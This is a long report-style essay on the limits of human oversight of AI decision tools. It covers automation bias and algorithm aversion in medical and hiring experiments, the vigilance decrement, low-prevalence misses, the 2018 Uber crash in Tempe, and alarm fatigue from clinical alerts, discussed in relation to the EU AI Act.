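
How far experience protects people is less certain. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for bulging arteries in brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 in both conditions. They seem to have ignored the false findings, unlike the senior radiologists in the mammography study, but each group had so few readers that one unusually skeptical or trusting person could change the result.

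Both studies mostly concern the output the machine gave, but a pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026, looked at what it left out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader found 71 per cent of these cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it.

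Readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed, although eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked at these cancers only slightly less. Their fixations were slightly shorter and less frequent (0.44 a second against 0.47).

The AI's false alarms did no such harm. In the 14 cases where it marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared the woman 39 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent without AI, possibly because the tool displays a score with each mark and a low score may reassure a reader who would otherwise have worried. The exact figures will not carry over to a hospital, because every reader did the unaided round first and cases this difficult are far more common in the test set than in screening. The pattern is still awkward for the law, because readers handled the errors they could see on the screen quite well but did worst when the AI missed something, and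 in those cases Article 14's duty to detect "anomalies" depends on the overseer finding what it missed.

### Doctors with a language model

A language model's wrong answers are fluent and come with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such answers in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

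Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received advice with no planted errors, while the other received flawed advice in half of its cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to gave the diagnostic reasoning an average of 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. The second group's averages include the cases without planted errors, so the loss on the flawed ones was probably larger.

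The trial is still relevant to newer models, even though they make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o. The researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how doctors respond to a plausible wrong answer, whichever model it comes from.

### Two hiring experiments that seem to disagree

Medical cases have a right answer, but in hiring an error may be visible only across many decisions, as when a tool favours one group among equally good candidates.

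Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people through an online panel for *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study led from the University of Washington. Participants didn't need hiring experience, and 528 provided usable data. For each job, they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided the fifth had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so each choice showed a preference between the groups.

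With no AI, or with AI that recommended one candidate from each group, participants chose White and non-White majorities at similar rates. When the AI recommended only the White candidates for a well-paid job, participants chose a White majority 90 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, which the researchers modelled on real language models, participants favoured each group at rates that did not differ significantly from the AI's, so in practice they did not correct the bias.

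Following the AI was fairly reasonable in each individual decision, though. The four candidates were equally good by design, so participants could use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse candidate. They also had nothing at stake. Still, the experiment shows that case-by-case review can pass on a bias intact when no individual decision looks wrong.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, got a different result with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were people who had earlier done a sums task or played a game in which they could repay a loan. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, and they earned more if an applicant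 they had chosen did well. A third worked alone, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

These professionals hardly deferred to the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendations. The researchers concluded that this was algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias.

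But the generic AI still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. They followed the discriminatory generic AI as often as the fair one. An overseer can evidently disregard most of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over thousands of decisions.

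The two experiments conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because people probably rely on a machine most when they have no view of their own. The Washington participants had little information besides the machine's output, while the European professionals could see age, education, income and an interview score, had opinions about all of them, and had money at stake in the choice.

### Following advice when it suits

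People who already have a view may accept advice that agrees with it and reject the rest, which researchers call selective adherence. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found it among front-line officials, who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, to the same extent whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

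Gaudeul and colleagues also found that professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred. But personal preferences influenced choices no more strongly with an AI than without one.

Selective adherence makes override records hard for auditors to interpret. In Poland's job centres, almost nobody changed the profile the computer assigned, which looked like rubber-stamping. An official who overrides one case in five looks much more conscientious, but may be overriding only the results that contradict a prejudice.

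People also often reject good advice outright. This happened in 75 per cent of studies on algorithmic advice and was strongest among experts, according to a *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues, summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Two of the article's four authors have commercial positions in autonomous medical care, so they have an interest in concluding that doctors hinder AI. The finding about aversion still fits the European experiment.

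Over-reliance may also be rarer in ordinary work than in experiments that plant errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is decent evidence that the doctors were not copying, but weaker evidence about whether they would have caught a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any.

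### Are two heads better than one?

If some people follow bad advice and others reject good advice, the combined result could go either way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the pair did worse, with an effect size of −0.23. (The effect size, Hedges' g, expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.)

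That average combines gains and losses. Adding the AI improved the result when people were better than it at the task, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. Pairs also performed worse in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what most oversight consists of, and much better in tasks that involved creating something.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among their studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some hope that the problem would fade as the technology improved. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same research group, weakens that hope. Across 171 results, human-AI pairs again did worse than the better partner alone, with an effect size of −0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the loss has not necessarily grown, but it persists.

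The same update also reports that, across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.53. Reviews that report benefits from human-AI teams often rely on this kind of comparison, which is useful for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a tool. For oversight, the relevant question is what a person adds to a system that already produces an answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model working alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it.

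A made-up example shows how a fairly attentive overseer can lower accuracy. A tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 20 of those errors but also overturns 3 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, about 29, so errors rise from 50 to 59. Overturning more than 20 correct outputs, or about 2 per cent, would be enough to lower accuracy. If the tool made only ten errors and the overseer still caught 40 per cent of them, more than four bad overrides in 990 correct cases would lower accuracy.

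Average accuracy is still an incomplete test of oversight. If the 20 errors the overseer caught would have cut off people's benefits, and the 29 they introduced cause only short delays, the overseer has done a good job. Under the AI Act, oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but few of these experiments weight errors by the harm they cause. Results also vary greatly between experiments, so an average can't show whether a person would help with a particular system.

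### Do explanations help?

The EDPS lists as a doubtful assumption the idea that overseers catch more mistakes when the system gives its reasons, and the experiments mostly support that doubt.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in written cases. Some cases came with a machine's recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. An expert panel had chosen the best treatments beforehand. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians made significantly worse choices than they did with no recommendation.

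A likely reason is that people can agree with a simple explanation without much effort, and it can sound sensible even when the recommendation is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reaches a similar conclusion from more recent data: explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes raise trust in wrong advice.

The European hiring experiment also used explanations. The professionals saw the AI's grade next to each of an applicant's characteristics. With the generic system, a screen might show two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". The professionals followed this openly discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so seeing its reasons was not enough to make them reject it. The experiment cannot show whether people would have done worse without explanations, because everyone who had an AI also had them.

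Wilson and colleagues cite some more favourable results, including research in which explanations reduced over-reliance and other work that found them more valuable when the task was difficult. This fits the idea that an explanation is useful if it makes an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. A radiology tool that outlines the suspicious area does this by showing the reader where to look, whereas a list of weights in a hiring tool does not help anyone check whether the applicant could do the job. Language models can produce explanations of any length and in any style. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* examined how different formats affect doctors' decisions, which was still unclear at the time.

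### What can a duty of awareness achieve?

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring providers to help overseers stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It does not name any others, such as algorithm aversion.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on too few. Providers control the interface and the instructions. But tiredness, workload, accountability and the social setting also contribute to the bias, and the deployer controls those. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the "training" and "support" a deployer owes its overseers include awareness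 of the bias. This reading is plausible, though the text does not require it.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can call a warning effective without checking whether it changed anything. If they are right, a provider would need evidence that its measures reduce over-reliance. But measures that push too hard could make overseers reject good outputs, and the Act gives providers less reason to prevent this. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in charge. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would bear the consequences of those errors.

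Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake alone. A regulator would need to examine many decisions and know which were wrong, and in hiring, people may not agree on that. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio is 75 per cent, which breaks the promise, but an overseer or a court applying discrimination law could still find the process fair. They consider expert witnesses the most practical form of proof. These witnesses could, for instance, examine time stamps for signs of inattention, which would have been easy to find in Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim.

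Laux and Ruschemeier also identify a gap in the Act's coverage. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude from its own assessment that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The duty of awareness about automation bias then never applies, although that bias is a reason to doubt that such a system has no influence. For systems still covered, they want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias may partly do this.

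All of this assumes that awareness reduces the bias, which is far from established. Flawed advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had 20 hours of training. Because every participant was trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) infers from the 90 per cent figure that people may recognise AI bias and still be unable to cancel it out. The experiment did not directly measure who had noticed the bias, but participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted towards them, by about 45 percentage points in one condition.

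Another of its results suggests that awareness may help only with familiar problems. People who considered the AI's recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when it favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, in line with a common stereotype, but shifted by 49 points when it favoured the other candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand appeared to make choices less stereotypical, by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

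Some evidence suggests that awareness helps. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the recommendations were biased. In the Dutch experiments, civil servants did not show the selective adherence that had appeared in an earlier sample. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in which the authorities used a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits. That is a reasonable guess, but a national scandal is a much stronger warning than a line in a user manual, and its effect may wear off.

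The European study comes closest to testing a warning. The researchers told the professionals using the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told those using the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate. Both groups followed their system equally often. The warning was about the AI's bias rather than the overseer's tendency to defer, so it does not quite match the awareness Article 14 describes, though it was more specific than the article requires. In interviews afterwards, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never found out whether its decisions, or their own, had been right.

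## How long can a person keep watching for rare errors?

Mistakes were common in the experiments on automation bias, but an overseer of a good system may go days without seeing one and still has to be ready for the next. Psychologists call sustained alertness to occasional signals "vigilance" and have studied it since the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock

British airmen hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, describes his "Clock Test", in which volunteers watched a simulated display for two hours. A hand moved round in regular steps, and they had to report the occasional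 double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

This fall in detection as a watching task goes on is called the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Noyes notes that amphetamines also helped in the short term. The review includes an experiment in which jumping spiders showed a similar decline. A lack of conscientiousness is therefore an unlikely explanation, and an instruction to "duly monitor" a system probably does little to prevent the decrement.

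A fall in detections can mean that people have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or that they now want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of real signals a person reports and F is the share of non-signals they report by mistake, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose an overseer starts a shift by flagging 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of correct ones, so that d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. Two hours later the figures are 70 and 5.5 per cent. Sensitivity is still 2.12, but the criterion has risen to 0.54: the overseer can distinguish good outputs from bad as well as before and has become slower to object. If false flags had stayed at 10 per cent, d′ would have dropped to 1.81, a real loss of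 ability.

According to the 2025 review, the criterion often rises during a watch, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Researchers still dispute how often sensitivity falls. In many experiments people raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly drop. A stricter criterion then shows up mostly as missed signals, which looks like lost sensitivity. People may also have stopped looking at the display, which neither criterion nor sensitivity captures well.

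### Hard work that looks like idleness

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed behavioural, neural and questionnaire evidence in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and concluded that keeping watch is mentally demanding and stressful. Grier et al. (2003) also link failures of vigilance to a drain on people's capacity to process information rather than to a drop in arousal. Psychologists had long blamed the vigilance decrement on boredom, with too little happening to keep the watcher alert.

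The National Research Council chapter reports that people doing vigilance tasks rated their workload near the top of the scale on a standard questionnaire, generally higher than the ratings for mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. It also reports that stress hormones rose in people who spent three hours watching for brighter lights, and that self-reported fatigue more than doubled over 40 minutes in another experiment. American soldiers became slower to notice targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty, and the researchers suggested limiting such duty to an hour or less.

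According to the 2025 review, probably no single theory explains every case. Mind-wandering is one of the alternatives to the idea that monitoring drains a person's capacity. The choice of theory matters less than the measurements to anyone drawing up a rota. A manager who thinks of monitoring as a rest between more demanding tasks will give overseers too few breaks. Busy periods can also affect later performance. In one experiment, people who switched from two monitoring tasks to one initially did worse than people who had done only one throughout.

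### When there is little to find

A fresh overseer with unlimited time will also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

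Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. About 1 per cent of the mammograms in that combined workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the 100 mammograms in one sitting, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

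Rarity was not the only difference between the two readings, because the second took place in a laboratory, with no patient's treatment at stake. But doctors would probably try harder with patients they believe are real, so motivation is a poor explanation for the practice's misses. Weak readers don't explain all the misses either, since all six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

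How well people spot an error may depend on how often that particular kind of error appears. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An overseer who reliably catches a system's usual mistakes could therefore be poor at noticing a new one, which is the "unexpected performance" that people are meant to detect under Article 14 of the AI Act.

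Knowing about the effect probably doesn't help much. One of the hospital researchers wrote in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to reduce it in seven ways, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they raised false alarms as well. (Seeded errors, known mistakes placed among real cases, rest on a similar idea.)

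### Why a better system is harder to oversee

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and an overseer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 100 get through. The provider then improves the system so that it makes only 50 errors, and the overseer, who now rarely sees one, catches 60 per cent. Only 20 get through, so the people affected are much better off. But the overseer now finds an error once every 333 decisions instead of every 25, and each remaining error is twice as likely to be missed.

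A smaller improvement can increase the number of missed errors. If errors fall from 500 to 400 but the overseer's catch rate drops from 80 to 70 per cent, the number missed rises from 100 to 120. These rates are invented, and nobody can infer the real ones from a laboratory result. An organisation would have to measure its overseers' catch rate again after each upgrade, because it may have changed.

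### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the overseer's job in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The overseer sat alone behind the wheel while the car drove itself. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Uber recommended a break every two and a half hours but required one only after four and a half hours of driving. She had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in self-driving mode.

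That night the car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the system had driven without interruption for the last 19. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put it, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

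The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. When the system detected an emergency, its design ruled out hard braking and left the response to the operator. It sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact. The Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

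The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also wrote that "humans are very poor at this task", referring to monitoring automation for failures. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

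Watching a television show is a choice, so the crash is better evidence about the job than about how fast attention fades in someone who is trying to stay alert. The Board considered long distraction a typical effect of complacency with automation, and the 18 other cases make it hard to blame only one careless employee. Uber later restored the second operator and installed cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

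### Sleep, night shifts and differences between people

The Board ruled out fatigue in Tempe, although the operator had got home from her previous shift at 3.15 that morning. In other settings, lack of sleep damages vigilance. In a simulated radar task described in the National Research Council chapter, detections fell from 100 to 70 per cent as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. Even one night without sleep makes people slower and less accurate. The impairment is worse at night and peaks in the early morning, when a round-the-clock service still needs someone at the screen.

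Tired people have brief lapses, some of them microsleeps, between periods of normal work, so a supervisor who checks on them for a minute may see nothing wrong. Rotating shifts are also a problem, because people detected fewer signals after moving their bedtime by several hours, even when they slept for their usual eight. Recovery can be fairly quick, though. In one study, four hours' sleep restored people who had been awake for 40 hours.

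People also differ in how well they sustain attention when rested. In one common test, a person watches a stream of digits and presses a key for every digit except, say, 3. People who report more everyday slips make more errors on it, as do people with traumatic brain injuries. But the 2025 review cites arguments that the test is too easy to measure sustained attention, so an employer would have weak grounds for using it to select overseers.

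### Does the laboratory exaggerate the decline?

Mackworth's volunteers watched a dull display they could not slow down, and nothing depended on the result. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, argue that psychologists have generalised too freely from such tasks. In a medical database, they found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement but only four of people doing real work. A wartime radar report found a decrement after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found none. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour did as well as those limited to 20 minutes. Norwegian radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, but raised far fewer false alarms.

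In an analysis of more than a million women's mammograms and 360 expert readers in England, the readers' cancer detection did not change measurably over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break. Most of them took more than two hours to read that many. As they went on, they read faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

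This is far stronger evidence about mammography than any laboratory task could provide. The researchers suggest the difference arises because the image stays on the screen until the reader has finished, readers choose their own breaks, and they care about finding cancer. Varied work may also help, up to a point. When the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tested men on a two-hour air-traffic display, those watching 4 or 8 targets showed no decline, while those watching 16 became steadily slower to respond.

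Steady performance can still include many misses. In the English data, about 19 per cent of the recorded cancers were found through symptoms within three years of screening, though some of these may not have been visible at screening. The low-prevalence effect, which the Boston hospital study found in the same kind of work, does not depend on how long the reader has been working.

The critics' argument therefore applies best to overseers who review cases one after another at their own pace, as a hiring manager could with enough time. It applies much less to someone supervising a moving vehicle or a live camera feed, where a signal can disappear before anyone sees it. Heavy quotas can also remove the control over pace that seems to protect radiologists. In the airport study, detection began to decline over time when images came quickly.

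Regulators limit how long people in some jobs can watch without a break. EU aviation rules restrict continuous viewing of baggage X-rays, with breaks every 20 to 30 minutes, and British guidance for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues oppose such limits for mammography because readers call back more women who are healthy for further tests just after a break. This is a good reason not to impose one interval on every high-risk AI system, but it does not rule out limits on live monitoring, where the person cannot pause the task to rest.

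## What happens when overseers get too many warnings?

The usual answer to the limits of human attention is to have software watch for rare errors and alert a person when something looks wrong. The overseer can do other work until an alert arrives, and then examine one case properly. The draft European standard has a clause on "alert-triggered" measures, and Gaube and colleagues include automated warning systems among the technology that can support an overseer.

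But the detector behind the alerts also makes mistakes. It misses some errors, which the overseer will then probably never see, and it flags some cases that are fine. After many warnings that were false or needed no action, people respond to new ones more slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. (Some people also cannot see or hear an alert in the form the system gives it.)

### Why most warnings can be wrong

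Take an AI system that has made 10,000 decisions, 1 per cent of them wrong. A detector catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the correct decisions. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 errors, along with 990 of the 9,900 correct decisions. The overseer gets 1,080 warnings, of which 90 are right. The share of warnings that turn out to be right is the positive predictive value (PPV), here about 8 per cent. In general,

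PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of cases that contain an error, s is the share of errors the detector catches, and f is the share of correct cases it flags by mistake.

Most of the warnings are false, even though the detector sounds accurate, because correct decisions outnumber errors by 99 to 1 and a tenth of them is far more than all the errors together. If the AI system improves, an even larger share of the warnings will be false. When only 0.1 per cent of decisions are wrong, the same detector produces nine correct warnings and 999 false ones per 10,000 decisions, and the PPV drops below 1 per cent.

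Most detectors score each case, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case triggers a warning. In the table below, the middle row is the earlier example, and the other two rows show what a lower and a higher threshold might do. The last two columns assume that each warning takes five minutes to check and that the organisation pays for 45 hours of checking.

| Threshold | Errors flagged, of 100 | False warnings | PPV | Hours to check every warning | Errors found in 45 hours |
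|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2,475 | 4% | 214 | about 21 |
| Middle | 90 | 990 | 8% | 90 | 45 |
| High | 70 | 198 | 26% | 22 | 70 |

The low threshold would be safest if the overseer checked every warning. With 45 hours, however, the overseer checks about a fifth of the warnings and finds about a fifth of the flagged errors. With the high threshold, 30 errors get no warning, but the overseer finds more than three times as many errors as with the low one. This assumes that overseers check warnings in no particular order. Starting with the highest scores would help, but it amounts to raising the threshold. The right threshold therefore depends on staffing, which the system's provider may know nothing about.

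### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have had too many alarms for decades. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but staff still heard 187 alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

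Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the other signals recorded at the time. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the patient's blood pressure was still pulsing normally. They found that 88.8 per cent of the alarms were false, a PPV of about 11 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 3.3 per cent for one slow rhythm to 68.7 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, which is usually fatal without treatment, according to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*.

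Even true alarms often required no action from the nurse. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to treat. Movement such as brushing one's teeth could also set off a monitor. The hospital caused some of the noise itself by changing the manufacturer's default alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, from a silent message to a beep, which kept sounding for patients who had the condition all the time.

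Drew and colleagues also describe a death that the press reported in 2010. A monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. An inspector who checked only for a working alarm and a nurse on duty would have found both.

### When is it right to dismiss a warning?

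Software that doctors use to prescribe drugs warns them about allergies, dangerous combinations and doses. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these alerts, in which doctors dismissed between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that inpatients' prescriptions in two Saudi hospitals triggered 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered, and that staff dismissed 95 per cent of all alerts.

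These dismissals were mistakes only if the alerts deserved attention. A doctor who replaces one blood thinner with another may get a warning about taking both, because the software still counts the old one as active. The doctor is right to ignore that warning. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 per cent) were clinically relevant, although the researchers had picked types of alert that doctors often dismissed.

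In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinical experts judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of dismissals appropriate. Most dismissals of allergy alerts were appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely. For alerts about older patients, only 14.3 to 57 per cent of dismissals were appropriate. For alerts about drug combinations, the figure varied from 0 to 95 per cent, so a hospital cannot decide which alerts to switch off by type alone. The Saudi reviewers even found that allergy alerts were among those staff most often dismissed wrongly.

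Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether patients were harmed, and all five linked inappropriate dismissals to more harm. In six intensive care units in Boston, pharmacists judged 82 per cent of 2,448 dismissals by doctors appropriate. When the patient then received the drug, possible or definite harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate dismissals, about six times the rate for appropriate ones (2.7 of every 100). Nearly all of these events were only possibly due to the drug, since very ill patients develop the same problems for other reasons.

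A dismissal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the quality of oversight. The reasons doctors enter for dismissing alerts don't help much either. "Will monitor" was among the most common in the review, and a doctor can choose it without intending to monitor. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing false alerts can become a habit that carries over to true ones.

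The Boston hospital had earlier trimmed its alerts to make them more relevant. When it moved to a commercial record system in 2015, it lost those changes, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. The doctors and patients were much the same, so the extra dismissals probably weren't caused by doctors becoming less diligent.

### A widely used sepsis alarm

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, kills quickly, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model flagged 18 per cent of patients but missed 67 per cent of those who developed sepsis.

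Epic's sepsis alerts were right 12 per cent of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff had to assess eight patients to find one case. Epic had reported much better results, partly because it dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in, because an alert at that point gives nobody new information. The hospital had already paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, after nurses complained about the number they were getting.

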